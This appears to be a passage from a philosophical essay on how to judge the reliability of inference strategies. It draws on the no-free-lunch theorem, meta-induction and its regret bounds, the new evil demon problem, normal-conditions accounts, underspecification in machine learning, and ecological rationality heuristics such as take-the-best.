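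The proof is short when there are only three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each labelled 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings. The learner receives the labels of *a* and *b* and has to guess the label of *c*, using a rule that gives a definite guess for each pair of labels. Each of the four possible pairs occurs in two labellings, which differ only in the label of *c*. The rule makes the same guess in both, so it is right in exactly one. Any such rule is therefore right in four of the eight labellings.

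The table applies this to a rule that guesses the shared label when *a* and *b* agree, and guesses 0 when they differ.

| Labels of *a* and *b* | Guess for *c* | Labelling in which the guess is right | Labelling in which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

A rule that always makes the opposite guess is right in the four labellings of the last column. Guessing at random does no better. A rule that guesses 1 with probability *p* is right with probability *p* when the label is 1 and 1 − *p* when the label is 0, which average to a half. With more inputs, the same argument applies to each unseen input separately.

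Wolpert's main example is cross-validation, a common way of choosing between algorithms in which researchers train each algorithm on part of the data, test it on the rest, and choose the one that makes the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation chooses the algorithm that makes the most errors. The two procedures do equally well when averaged over all labellings. Wolpert grants that it is difficult to construct a problem on which anti-cross-validation wins. He weights all labellings equally to show that anyone who prefers one algorithm is making an assumption about which problems the world contains, and he does not recommend believing that all labellings are equally probable.

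Reliability over all logically possible domains is therefore the wrong standard. A learner that beats chance on some labellings must do worse than chance on others, so failure in some domain is not in itself evidence that the forecaster's method is defective. Bishop and Trout's standard avoids this problem because the expected range includes only problems that a person is likely to meet. Henderson and Horgan's standard needs a way to weight some worlds more heavily than others. In the three-input case, two labellings fit the data the learner has received, and if they have equal weight, no guess is better than any other.

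### What the equal weights assume

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that equal weights amount to assuming that learning is impossible. In one of their examples, someone predicts each morning whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Suppose it has been tasty 100 mornings in a row. Two sequences of 101 mornings start this way, one ending with a tasty bowl and one not, and equal weights make them equally probable. The probability of a tasty bowl tomorrow is then 50%, as it was on the first morning.

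Someone who wants to treat all possibilities equally still has to choose which possibilities to treat equally, and different choices can give very different results. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) explains that one can give equal weight to every long-run proportion of tasty mornings instead of every sequence, which sounds just as impartial. After *k* tasty mornings out of *n*, the probability that the next will be tasty is then (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 101/102, or about 99%.

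Wolpert argued against critics who propose other weights that as many sets of weights favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only applies equal weighting to the sets of weights themselves, where it needs a justification just as much. They also see little reason to think that the universe generates learning problems according to any objective probabilities.

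They do accept a weaker result that needs no weights. Every algorithm that predicts from data alone does badly on some problem on which another algorithm does well. But many standard algorithms also require the user to supply a model, a set of candidate rules. One common method, empirical risk minimisation, chooses the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the examples.

In the three-input case, suppose the model contains just two rules, "every label is 0" and "every label is 1". If *a* and *b* both have the label 1, the method chooses the second rule and guesses 1 for *c*. Whenever one of the two rules is true of all three inputs, this method guesses correctly, while a method that chose the rule with the most errors would guess wrongly. Over all eight labellings, the two methods are right equally often, but anyone with good reason to trust the model has equally good reason to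 prefer the first method.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a general guarantee. Suppose the model contains *N* rules and the user has *n* examples, drawn independently from one distribution. On new cases from that distribution, the expected error rate of the chosen rule is higher than that of the best rule in the model by at most

√(ln *N* / (2*n*)).

With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.059, or 6 percentage points. The guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem. If there are a great many inputs and their labels are random, every rule in the model will be wrong about half the time, so a rule can be within 6 points of the best one and still predict no better than chance.

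How useful the guarantee is depends on the model. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* leaves open how to justify the choice of model, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) repeats that no model has an absolute justification. Asking for one leads back to the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century and which asks what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that with deep neural networks, it is not even clear where the method ends and the model begins. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, so it does not cover the forecaster's first mornings in the valley.

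### Doing nearly as well as the best available method

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz gives up the demand for reliability. He looks for a strategy that, in every environment, does nearly as well as the best method a person has access to. He proposes meta-induction, which means using the past success of prediction methods to decide how far to rely on each.

*The Impact of Meta-Induction* describes this as a game with many rounds. In each round, several methods predict the next event. The meta-inductivist sees their predictions and makes her own, and then the event occurs. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, which measures how far off it was. For example, a forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.8 could have a loss of 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it stays dry.

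Copying whichever method has done best so far can go badly wrong. In one simulation, a meta-inductivist following this policy chooses among four methods, each of which is wrong exactly when she copies it. After the first round she is wrong every time, while the four methods are right three quarters of the time on average. Something similar happens in a stock market bubble, when a forecast that a share will rise leads so many people to buy it that the price later crashes.

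A safer policy is to predict a weighted average of all the methods' predictions. A method whose total loss so far is *L* has weight e^(−η*L*), where η controls how quickly the weights respond to success. With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, a suitable η is about 0.136. A method then has about 3.9 times the weight of one that has lost 10 more, and nearly 900 times the weight of one that has lost 50 more.

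The meta-inductivist's regret is the amount by which her loss exceeds that of the best method. One can limit it by following *W*, the sum of the weights. With *m* methods, each starting at a weight of 1, *W* starts at *m*. After *n* rounds, *W* is at least as large as the best method's own weight, so ln *W* is at least −η*L*<sub>best</sub>. A standard inequality implies that in each round ln *W* falls by at least η times the meta-inductivist's loss, minus η²/8. If her total loss is *L*<sub>meta</sub>, then

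−η*L*<sub>best</sub> ≤ ln *m* − η*L*<sub>meta</sub> + *n*η²/8,

and therefore

*L*<sub>meta</sub> − *L*<sub>best</sub> ≤ (ln *m*)/η + *n*η/8.

A larger η makes the first term smaller, because she finds the best method sooner, but it makes the second term larger, because she reacts more to results that may mislead her. The sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln *m* / *n*). Dividing by *n* then gives

average regret per round ≤ √(ln *m* / (2*n*)).

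For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, this is √(ln 10 / 2000), or about 0.034 per round. Over the whole game, she loses at most about 34 more than the best method. This version requires her to know the number of rounds in advance. The theorem in *The Impact of Meta-Induction* drops that requirement, but its bound of 1.78 × √(ln *m* / *n*) is higher, at about 0.085 per round.

The number of methods has little effect on the bound, which rises only from 0.034 to about 0.083 with a million methods instead of 10. The number of rounds matters much more. With 10 methods and five rounds, the bound is 0.48. Someone who faces a single unfamiliar problem gets almost no protection from the bound.

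The bound holds for any sequence of events, even one that an opponent designs to mislead the meta-inductivist, so a move from the coast to the valley does not invalidate it. It requires a finite, fixed set of methods. The meta-inductivist must see every method's prediction before making her own and learn every method's loss after each round. She must also be free to give an average of the predictions, and the loss of an average must never exceed the average of the losses. If she can only answer yes or no, she can choose at random according to the weights, but then the bound applies to her expected loss, and only if the events do not depend on her random choices.

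In a reply to Wolpert, Schurz (2023) stresses that meta-induction does not rely on any particular weighting of possible worlds, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem relies on one that is unfavorable to induction. The theorem is compatible with the results on meta-induction, because if all sequences of wet and dry days have equal weight, every method, including meta-induction, has an expected loss of a half.

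Schurz also uses meta-induction to defend ordinary induction. Methods that extrapolate from past events have so far predicted much better than clairvoyance, so a meta-inductivist should favour them. This gives people a reason to rely on such methods now, though it would disappear if clairvoyants started to do better. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) extends the approach from single predictions to general claims.

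The best available method may still be poor, and *The Impact of Meta-Induction* acknowledges that meta-induction cannot succeed without competent methods to draw on. Suppose the forecaster brings ten coastal methods to the valley, where the best of them has an average loss of 0.45. She could get 0.5 by giving rain a 50% probability every morning. After 1,000 mornings, or nearly three years, the bound guarantees only that her average loss is at most about 0.484. To do much better, she would need a new method, perhaps one that takes account of the valley's winds.

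The bound also compares her with the best single method over the whole period, which may be a low standard when conditions change. Suppose one method is always right for the first 500 mornings and always wrong for the next 500, while another does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 0.5, so she can satisfy the bound while doing no better than a coin toss, even though switching from the first method to the second after 500 mornings would have given her a perfect record.

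## Is it enough to be reliable in the conditions a strategy was made for?

By a lenient standard, an inference strategy is good if it is reliable in the conditions it was made for (its home conditions), however badly it does elsewhere. Similarly, nobody calls a kitchen scale faulty for giving wrong readings on a rolling ship. The forecaster's method is good by this standard because she developed it on the coast and it works there. The standard resembles accuracy in the proper domain, except that home conditions include the surroundings, such as the light or the absence of interference, as well as the kind of input. It also avoids the problem raised by the no-free-lunch theorem, since it does not require success everywhere.

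Philosophers came to the lenient standard mostly through a thought experiment about someone whose strategies fail completely through no fault of her own.

### The new evil demon problem

Stewart Cohen devised the new evil demon problem and first published it in 1983, in a paper with Keith Lehrer. Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, illustrates it with two women. Norma walks around a park, and her beliefs about what she sees are generally true. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat while a computer feeds them to her, so her belief that there is a tree in front of her is false.

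Perception is unreliable in Vicki's world, so simple reliabilism implies that her beliefs about her surroundings are unjustified. Many philosophers disagree, because Vicki has no hint of the deception and responds to her experiences just as Norma does. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz concluded from such cases that reliability has nothing to do with justification.

Some reliabilists accept that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified but add that she is rational or blameless in holding them. Beddor illustrates blamelessness with a driver who does 61 miles an hour where the limit is 60, because his speedometer has just broken and shows 59. The driver is speeding, but he has a good excuse. Beddor doubts that a deceived person has only an excuse. If it seems to Vicki that she is sipping coffee, it would be odd for her to believe that she isn't, or to suspend judgment, so in some sense she believes what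 she should.

Other reliabilists agree that Vicki is justified. They measure the reliability of perception outside the vat, so they have to explain which conditions count and why.

### Whose conditions are normal?

In 1986 Goldman proposed measuring reliability in normal worlds, meaning possible worlds that fit people's general beliefs about the actual world. Perception is reliable in normal worlds, so by this standard Vicki's beliefs are justified even though her own world is not normal.

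Goldman gave up this proposal two years later. One objection that Graham collects is that people's general beliefs may themselves be unjustified, as in a society that believes in witchcraft. If the beliefs contain a hidden contradiction, no world fits all of them, so there are no normal worlds. Another objection, which Goldman credited to Cohen, concerns a planet whose inhabitants accurately detect their surroundings through clairvoyance waves, which work much as light and sound do on Earth. Clairvoyance is unreliable in the worlds that people on Earth consider normal, yet the inhabitants' beliefs seem justified.

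The aliens' case suggests that normal conditions should be defined separately for each strategy. Jarrett Leplin made a similar proposal in 2007, defining a reliable method as one that would never produce or sustain a false belief in normal conditions. He counted conditions as normal if they typically hold when the method applies and its users take them for granted.

Christensen (2007), in *Three Questions about Leplin's Reliabilism*, applies this definition to the habit of trusting the Encyclopedia Britannica. Normally, experts write the articles and editors check them, but a few errors still get through, so the habit fails the definition, which allows none. One could add to the normal conditions that the encyclopedia is right about the matter in question. The habit would then pass, but so would trusting a Ouija board, since people who consult one take for granted that it is right. One could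 exclude the Ouija board by requiring that normal conditions typically hold. But a method that is typically right is just one with a high share of true outputs, so mentioning normal conditions would add nothing.

The forecaster could abuse the lenient standard in the same way, by calling a morning normal only if the weather did what the sky had suggested. Something other than the strategy's success on the day has to determine which conditions it was made for.

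In *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, Graham holds that, roughly, a belief is warranted (a term he uses interchangeably with "justified") if it comes from a normally functioning process that has the function of forming true beliefs and is reliable in normal conditions. Like several other philosophers, he thinks functions come from history. On Larry Wright's 1973 account, the heart's function is to pump blood, since hearts exist because they pump blood, and blood gets pumped because hearts exist. Similarly, people have vision because it represents nearby objects accurately. Ouija boards don't have the function of forming true beliefs, because nobody keeps them for a record of correct answers.

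If Vicki has ordinary human ancestors, her visual system has the same function as Norma's and works just as well, so her beliefs are warranted. In *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?* (2020), Graham distinguishes two grades of warrant. Vicki has the grade that requires only normal functioning, while Norma also has the grade that requires normal functioning in normal conditions. The aliens' beliefs are warranted too, provided their clairvoyance evolved because it was accurate.

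Beddor points out a complication. Suppose that deceived people like Vicki, and all their ancestors, had always lived in a demon's world. Their vision would never have tracked anything, so tracking would not be its function, and there would be no normal conditions in which to assess it. Their beliefs would then be unjustified, even though their experiences were the same as Norma's.

Beddor also imagines Noramoon, who belongs to a species with evolved clairvoyance but is born without it. An hour after her birth, exposure to radioactive waste happens to give her an even more reliable form of the ability. He is inclined to think her beliefs are as justified as those of her relatives. If he is right, the origin of a person's own strategy matters less than it first seems, though the history of similar strategies in her species may still matter.

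Beddor's survey treats appeals to normal conditions as still under debate, but he raises difficulties for each version he discusses. He is cautiously optimistic about combining reliabilism with evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it.

### Temp and the hidden helper

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes a man called Temp, who checks the temperature of a room on a broken thermometer. Its reading changes at random within a certain range. A hidden helper controls the heating and makes the room match the reading whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, so Temp is always right.

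Suppose the thermometer is equally likely to show any whole number from 15 to 24 degrees. Temp is always right with the helper, but he is right 10% of the time if the helper leaves and the room stays at 20 degrees.

Pritchard holds that Temp does not know the temperature, because the room adjusts to his beliefs when it should be the other way around. He argues that no requirement about how often a belief would be true in other possible situations can capture this. He thinks knowledge also requires that the person's success come from an ability.

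Beddor and Pavese, in *Modal Virtue Epistemology*, think the right account of normal conditions can deal with Temp. They start from skills, and suggest that the normal conditions for a task are those people would consider fair for performing and assessing it. In their example, Marie is terrible at basketball, but a guardian angel guides every shot she takes into the basket. Normal conditions cannot simply be favourable ones, because the angel's help is very favourable and Marie still lacks skill. Nor can they simply be common ones, because she would still lack skill in a world where most athletes had angels. Beddor and Pavese suspect that fair conditions are difficult to define precisely without circularity, but they think people show an unspoken grasp of them when they set up competitions.

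On their account, a belief is justified if the person's way of forming it succeeds in a high enough proportion of normal situations. Knowledge requires success in every situation at least as normal as the actual one. Temp does not know the temperature because he would usually be wrong in a room with the same broken thermometer and no helper, which is a more normal situation than his. His belief is justified because in fully normal situations there is no helper and the thermometer works.

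That verdict concerns Temp's strategy of reading a thermometer, but one can also assess the thermometer itself as a device that turns temperatures into readings. In a fair test without the helper, it would be right only one time in ten, so it is defective despite its perfect record. Judging a strategy by the conditions it was made for can therefore be stricter than judging it by its results.

The answer depends largely on how one describes the task. Beddor and Pavese imagine Archie, an archer who is middling at best in ordinary weather but much better in gales. They count him as skilled at hitting the bullseye in a gale, but would hesitate to call him skilled at hitting the bullseye in general. Similarly, the forecaster is skilled at forecasting on the coast, but if the task is forecasting in general, a fair test might well include valleys. Almost any strategy works for some task if the task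 is described narrowly enough, so a defender of the lenient standard needs a reason for choosing one description over another.

### What fixes the home conditions?

For a program trained on examples, "the conditions it was made for" could mean at least four things: the examples it learned from, the cases engineers used to select it, the purpose its designers had in mind, or the way people use it now.

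Suppose a program reads handwritten postcodes. Its engineers trained twenty versions of it on envelopes addressed in ink and in pencil. They kept the version that made the fewest errors on a separate set of envelopes, all addressed in ink. They intended it for any handwriting a person could read. The sorting office that bought it sends envelopes addressed in pencil to a clerk, but one reaches the program, which misreads it.

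| What fixes the home conditions | Is the pencil envelope inside them? | Does the error count against the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning history | Yes, the training examples included pencil | Yes |
| Selection history | No, the engineers chose this version for its results on ink | No |
| Designers' intention | Yes, they intended it for any legible handwriting | Yes |
| Present use | No, the office uses it for ink | No |

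Every row has the same program, the same envelope and the same wrong answer, so two people who accept the lenient standard can disagree about whether this error counts.

It is hard to appeal to a strategy's history if the strategy never worked. If a technician had scrambled the labels on the training envelopes, the program would have learned nothing useful, so it would have no past success to give it a function. The same is true of the vision of people who had always lived in a demon's world. Most people would still call the program defective, presumably because its engineers meant it to read postcodes. Beddor notes that functions can come from intentions, as when a car's fuel gauge has the function of showing the fuel level because someone designed it to.

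Even when a program works, its training history may not settle what its function is. Training keeps the internal settings that produce the right labels for the training envelopes. We could describe the function of these settings as reading handwriting, or as reading only the kinds of handwriting on those envelopes. Both descriptions fit the training equally well, but they differ on whether misreading an unfamiliar style counts as a failure to perform that function.

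The philosopher Alvin Plantinga explains proper function through a design plan. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*, one can model such a plan as a set of entries, each giving a circumstance, a response and a purpose. Few engineers think through every circumstance, so their intentions can be incomplete. If they never considered pencil, their plan has no entry for it, and their intention does not settle whether the error counts.

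A method can also work as its designer intended while its user has no reason to trust the result. In an example that Beddor adapts from Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a device that gives a patient accurate beliefs about the temperature. The device does what she designed it to do, so the functional account implies that the patient's beliefs are justified. Many philosophers deny this, because the patient has no idea why exact temperatures keep coming into his head.

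A drawback of present use is that it can change while the program stays the same. If the clerk retires and the office starts to feed in pencil envelopes every day, pencil becomes part of the home conditions, and errors on those envelopes begin to count. On this view, a misapplication also stops being a misapplication if people repeat it for long enough.

The most useful candidate depends on who is asking. A buyer who wants a refund will care about what the makers intended and promised, while an engineer who wants to prevent the next error will look at the training examples.

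### Equal at home, different elsewhere

Even when everyone agrees on what conditions two strategies were made for, the lenient standard rates them the same if they do equally well in those conditions. Critics object that this can hide an important difference between them.

Suppose two strategies learn from ten examples, one for each whole number *x* from 1 to 10, where the right answer is *y* = 2*x*. The first strategy learns to double *x*. The second stores the examples and gives the answer from the nearest one. Both get all ten examples right. At *x* = 11, the first gives 22, but the second gives 20 because its nearest example is *x* = 10. At *x* = 30, the first gives 60 and the second still gives 20.

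Many other rules fit the same ten examples. Take

*y* = 2*x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)…(*x* − 10).

When *x* is any whole number from 1 to 10, one of the brackets is zero, so the added term is zero and *y* = 2*x* for any *c*. At *x* = 30, the brackets multiply to about 73 trillion, so even if *c* is one trillionth, the answer is about 133 instead of 60. With a suitable *c*, the formula can give any answer at *x* = 30, so a perfect score on the ten examples doesn't limit what a strategy will do there.

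Psychologists draw a similar contrast between rule-based and exemplar-based judgment. Trippas and Pachur (2019), in *Ways to learn from experience*, calculate how each strategy would value objects that have or lack each of four features. In one environment the features are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an object's value is the sum for the features it has. A rule-based strategy learns these weights, so it can correctly value an object with all four features at 1 even if every object in its training was worth less. An exemplar-based strategy judges an object by its similarity to remembered ones and has difficulty with values outside the range in its training.

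The rule-based strategy does worse in a second environment, where the relationship is curved. There an object's value rises to 1 when the old weights add up to 0.5, and then falls to 0.16 for an object with all four features. A strategy that can only add up weights cannot follow this curve. With the weights fitted in the demonstration, its answer for the object with all four features is

0.74 − 0.09 + 0.16 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.74,

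which is far from 0.16. The exemplar-based strategy can represent any pattern it meets in training, including this one. These are calculations of what each strategy would answer, so they do not show which one people use. They do show that being better at going beyond the training range in one environment can come with being worse at fitting another.

Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google reported that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on test cases like the training cases but behave differently in use. They trained models repeatedly, changing little more than the random numbers used at the start, and found these differences in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing.

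Those models are now several generations old, and later findings are mixed. John Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that, across many image-recognition models, higher accuracy on familiar images usually went with higher accuracy on unfamiliar ones, though the link was weak for some kinds of change. Damien Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which the relationship was sometimes reversed. Performance in familiar conditions is therefore often useful evidence about performance in unfamiliar ones, but it can mislead, and it cannot show which of two models with the same score will do better in unfamiliar conditions.

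A defender of the lenient standard can accept all of this and still deny that a strategy is faulty because it does worse than another outside the conditions it was made for. Two watches may keep equally good time on land even though only one is waterproof. A swimmer should buy that one, but the other is not defective. Similarly, someone who expects large values of *x* has good reason to prefer the doubling rule, even if nothing is wrong with using the nearest-example strategy for numbers up to 10.

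The defence is weaker if the task extends beyond the conditions the strategy was made for. Beddor and Pavese describe Wendy, a competent archer whose arrow misses because of an unforeseen gust. Her shot still shows skill, because it would have succeeded in normal conditions. They observe that people's judgments about which conditions are normal depend partly on whether something external interferes with the task. Nothing external interferes at *x* = 30, which is just a larger number. If the task is to double numbers, 30 is a fair test, and the nearest-example strategy fails it.

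However, the ten examples do not establish that the task is to double numbers. Suppose *x* is the number of days a library book is overdue, and the library charges £2 a day up to a maximum of £20. The nearest-example strategy then gives the right fine for a book 30 days late, while the doubling rule overcharges the borrower by £40.

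## Should reliability be judged separately for each environment?

Whether critics demand success everywhere or only in home conditions, they give a strategy a single verdict. It may be simpler to say that the forecaster's method is good on the coast and bad in the valley, without asking whether it is good in general. Psychologists who study ecological rationality judge strategies roughly this way, and Dusi (2024), in *Reliabilist epistemology meets bounded rationality*, proposes changing reliabilism to match.

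### Comparing strategies within an environment

The economist Herbert Simon compared rational behaviour to scissors. One blade is the structure of the task and the other is what the reasoner can compute, and both are needed to cut. Gigerenzer (2019) builds on this idea in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, calling a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of an environment.

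Gigerenzer thinks the rules of logic and probability can guide people only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where people know every possible future state and every consequence of each action. A lottery is a small world, but chess is not, because it has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, too many for any person or machine to check. People therefore can't measure a chess strategy against perfect play, but they can compare two strategies by playing them against each other and counting the wins.

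In a 2009 principle quoted by Dusi, Henry Brighton and Peter Todd call a mechanism ecologically rational in an environment, relative to another mechanism, when it outperforms the other there on some criterion. The criterion is usually accuracy, but it can also be speed or frugality (using little information). To call the forecaster's method ecologically rational, we therefore have to name an environment, a rival method and a criterion. On the coast, her method might be more accurate than guessing from the season, and less accurate but much faster than a weather service's computer model.

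Consistency is a poor substitute for these criteria. Gigerenzer cites a study of 133 economists and their beliefs about screening for prostate cancer. Those whose beliefs were consistent with the rules of probability did not hold more true beliefs than the others. The study covered only one medical decision, but it shows that people can be consistent without being accurate.

### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two options scores higher on some criterion. In Dusi's example, someone must judge which of two companies is more creditworthy. The available cues include financial flexibility, efficiency and staff qualifications, and each cue is either positive or not.

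The heuristic ranks cues by validity, which is

*v* = *C* / (*C* + *W*).

Here *C* is the number of past pairs in which the cue pointed to the more creditworthy company, and *W* is the number in which it pointed to the less creditworthy one. If financial flexibility differed in 50 past pairs, and the more flexible company was the more creditworthy in 40 of them, the cue's validity is 40/50, or 0.8. Pairs in which the cue has the same value for both companies don't count.

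Take-the-best has three rules:

1. **Search:** look at the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. **Stopping:** stop at the first cue that is positive for one company and not for the other. If there is no such cue, guess.
3. **Decision:** choose the company for which that cue is positive.

A more thorough method is to give every cue a weight, add up the weights of each company's positive cues, and choose the company with the higher total. Suppose company A has only the first cue, while company B has the second and third.

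| Weights of the three cues | Total for A | Total for B | Choice by weighted sum | Choice by take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 | 0.75 | A | A |
| 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 1 | 1.7 | B | A |

Weights like those in the first row are non-compensatory, meaning that each is greater than the sum of all the weights after it:

*W*<sub>*j*</sub> > *W*<sub>*j*+1</sub> + *W*<sub>*j*+2</sub> + …

With such weights, the two methods always agree. Suppose the first cue that separates the companies favours A and has weight *W*<sub>*j*</sub>. The cues before it add the same amount to both totals. Even if every later cue favours B, their weights add up to less than *W*<sub>*j*</sub>, so A still has the higher total. If the best possible weights for an environment are non-compensatory and rank the cues in the same order as take-the-best, no weighted sum can beat take-the-best there.

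These weights cannot simply be the validities, although Dusi describes a weighted sum that uses them. A cue that is right more often than not has a validity above 0.5, so the validities of two such cues add up to more than 1, and no third cue can have a validity that high. The condition makes more sense for weights fitted to the environment, for example by a statistical analysis of how much each cue contributes.

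Take-the-best can still do well when the condition fails. Three cues allow eight cue profiles, which form 28 pairs of different profiles. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the two methods disagree only on the pair in the table. If the weights give the true ranking, take-the-best is right on the other 27 pairs. Its accuracy is then about 96% if all 28 pairs are equally common, but only 40% if the pair in the table makes up 60% of the cases.

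### How ignoring evidence can help

So far take-the-best has only tied with the best weighted sum. Researchers have found that it sometimes does better than a weighted sum, even though it ignores some information. This happens because in practice people have to estimate the weights from past cases, and they may have few cases to use.

For numerical estimates, statisticians divide the expected squared error into three parts:

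expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average answer over many samples. Variance measures how much the answer changes from one sample to another, and noise is the part of the error that no method could predict.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and there is no noise. A flexible method learns from a sample of ten past cases. It gives 4 for half of all possible samples and 16 for the other half. Its average answer is 10, so it has no bias, but its variance, and therefore its expected squared error, is 36. A simple rule gives 12 or 14 equally often. Its average is 13, so its bias is 3 and its variance is 1. Its expected squared error is 9 + 1 = 10, which is lower than the flexible method's despite the bias.

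Now suppose each method learns from 100 cases, and variance is inversely proportional to the number of cases. The flexible method's error drops to 3.6, but the simple rule's only to 9 + 0.1 = 9.1. The flexible method is now better, although only the sample size has changed. Sample size is therefore one of the features that define an environment.

Take-the-best needs only the order of the cues, whereas a weighted sum needs their exact weights, which are harder to learn from a small sample. Dusi explains that in suitable non-compensatory environments the two methods have the same bias, but take-the-best tends to have less variance. He also lists successes for other simple methods. Choosing the tennis player whose name one recognises can predict Wimbledon matches better than experts or official rankings do, and short decision trees can predict bank failures better than complex statistical models.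 These examples do not show how often simple methods do better.

### Dusi's version of reliabilism

In 1986 Goldman gave failure to take account of all one's relevant evidence as an example of an unreliable process. Take-the-best ignores every cue after the one that decides the choice, so it is irrational by this standard. Dusi objects that it is sometimes more accurate than methods that use more of the evidence. He thinks simple reliabilism tacitly assumes that a reliable process must produce mostly true beliefs wherever anyone uses it. Goldman left the relevant range of situations vague, so this may be a gap in his theory more than an assumption. Either way, simple reliabilism has no way to classify take-the-best as rational in one environment and irrational in another.

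Restricting the assessment to normal conditions does not identify a single environment in which to judge a method. Normal conditions exclude hidden interference, such as the helper who adjusts the heating for Temp, but several weaker cues can together outweigh the strongest one without any interference. An environment where this happens is as fair a test of take-the-best as one in which the strongest cue always outweighs the others.

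Dusi therefore proposes that a reasoning process is rational in an environment if and only if it usually produces true beliefs there under normal conditions. He keeps the requirement of normal conditions because it excludes lucky interference. Suppose a guardian angel ensures that every choice made by take-the-best is correct. The choices are rational if and only if take-the-best would usually be right in that environment without the angel.

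Dusi also disagrees with Brighton and Todd's purely comparative standard. If one strategy is right 30% of the time and another 20%, the first outperforms the second, but Dusi says nobody would call it rational. He thinks ecological rationality implicitly requires accuracy, plausibly much greater than 50%, and he notes that the heuristics its supporters recommend are quite accurate.

This seems right about beliefs, but the example depends on how many answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who knew that a strategy was right only 20% of the time could reverse its answers and be right 80% of the time. The 30% strategy can be useful when there are many possible answers. If a doctor has to choose one of ten treatments and only one will work, a method that picks it 30% of the time is right three times as often as a random choice. If nothing better were available, it would be sensible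 for her to use the method, but not to believe that the chosen treatment will work. Dusi's account concerns belief, so it is consistent with both judgments.

Dusi concludes that take-the-best is irrational in environments where weaker cues can outweigh the strongest, because it tends to produce false beliefs there. But a method can be second best and still be right most of the time. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, take-the-best was right on 27 of the 28 pairs, which is reliable by almost any standard. Under the minimum, it would count as irrational only if the pair it gets wrong were common.

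It is harder to decide what belongs to the environment and what counts as interference. Dusi holds that someone deceived by a demon is rational, because perception works in normal, demon-free conditions. By this standard, the forecaster's first belief in the valley is irrational, because valleys are an environment and her method is unreliable there. Yet on that first morning she may have no more warning than the demon's victim. Dusi can reply that his standard assesses how well a method fits its surroundings, not whether the person is to blame. He must still explain why the standard should disregard the victim's surroundings but not the forecaster's.

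### Base-rate neglect in a changing world

The doctors who answered 95% to the Harvard problem neglected the base rate. Some psychologists suspect that neglecting base rates would do little harm in an environment where they keep changing. Gigerenzer gives the example of a parent deciding whether a child may play in a river. Nobody has seen a crocodile there for years, but one attacked someone yesterday. The years of safety should not reassure the parent, because the attack suggests the base rate has changed.

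Suppose it rains on 90% of days in the wet season and 10% in the dry season. In both seasons, the sky is cloudy on 80% of rainy days and clear on 80% of days without rain. A forecaster who looks only at the sky is right 80% of the time. A second forecaster uses Bayes' rule with the correct base rate. She always predicts the season's usual weather, because the sky provides evidence of only 4 to 1 against base-rate odds of 9 to 1, and she is right 90% of the time. But if she keeps using the wet season's base rate in the dry season, she still predicts rain every day and is right only 10% of the time. If her base rate is out of date for a fraction *s* of the time, her accuracy is 90 − 80*s* per cent, which is worse than the first forecaster's when *s* is more than an eighth.

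Todd and Goodie studied this with a computer simulation in *Testing the Ecological Rationality of Base Rate Neglect*. In each simulated lifetime, a learner saw one of two cues and predicted which of two events would follow, 10,000 times in a row. Depending on the environment, the base rate jumped to a new random value every 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 events. The accuracy of the cues changed in the same way, but on its own schedule. Pairing the six intervals for the base rate with the six for cue accuracy gave 36 environments, and they ran 50 lifetimes in each.

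They compared five strategies. Four relied on a fading memory in which an event lost half its weight after 100 further events. Of these, one combined base rates and cues by Bayes' rule, one used only the cues, one used only the base rates, and one used the cues but shifted its estimate five percentage points toward the base rate. The fifth strategy was a simple neural network that adjusted its links between cues and events after each prediction. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

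| Strategy | All 36 environments | Base rates change much faster than cue accuracy | Cue accuracy changes much faster than base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| Cues, slightly adjusted | 69% | 73% | 66% |
| Neural network | 68% | 65% | 70% |
| Cues only | 66% | 72% | 59% |
| Base rates only | 66% | 59% | 72% |

Ignoring base rates reduced performance by only two percentage points when base rates changed at least ten times as often as cue accuracy, but by 15 points when cue accuracy was less stable than base rates. The overall figure of 66% does not show this difference.

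The strategy still never beat Bayes' rule in the table, so by Brighton and Todd's principle it was not ecologically rational compared with Bayes' rule when judged by accuracy. The case for it is better when it is judged by frugality, since it uses two of the four counts that Bayes' rule needs. Todd and Goodie also found that longer memories almost always reduced accuracy, because they mixed outdated events with current ones.

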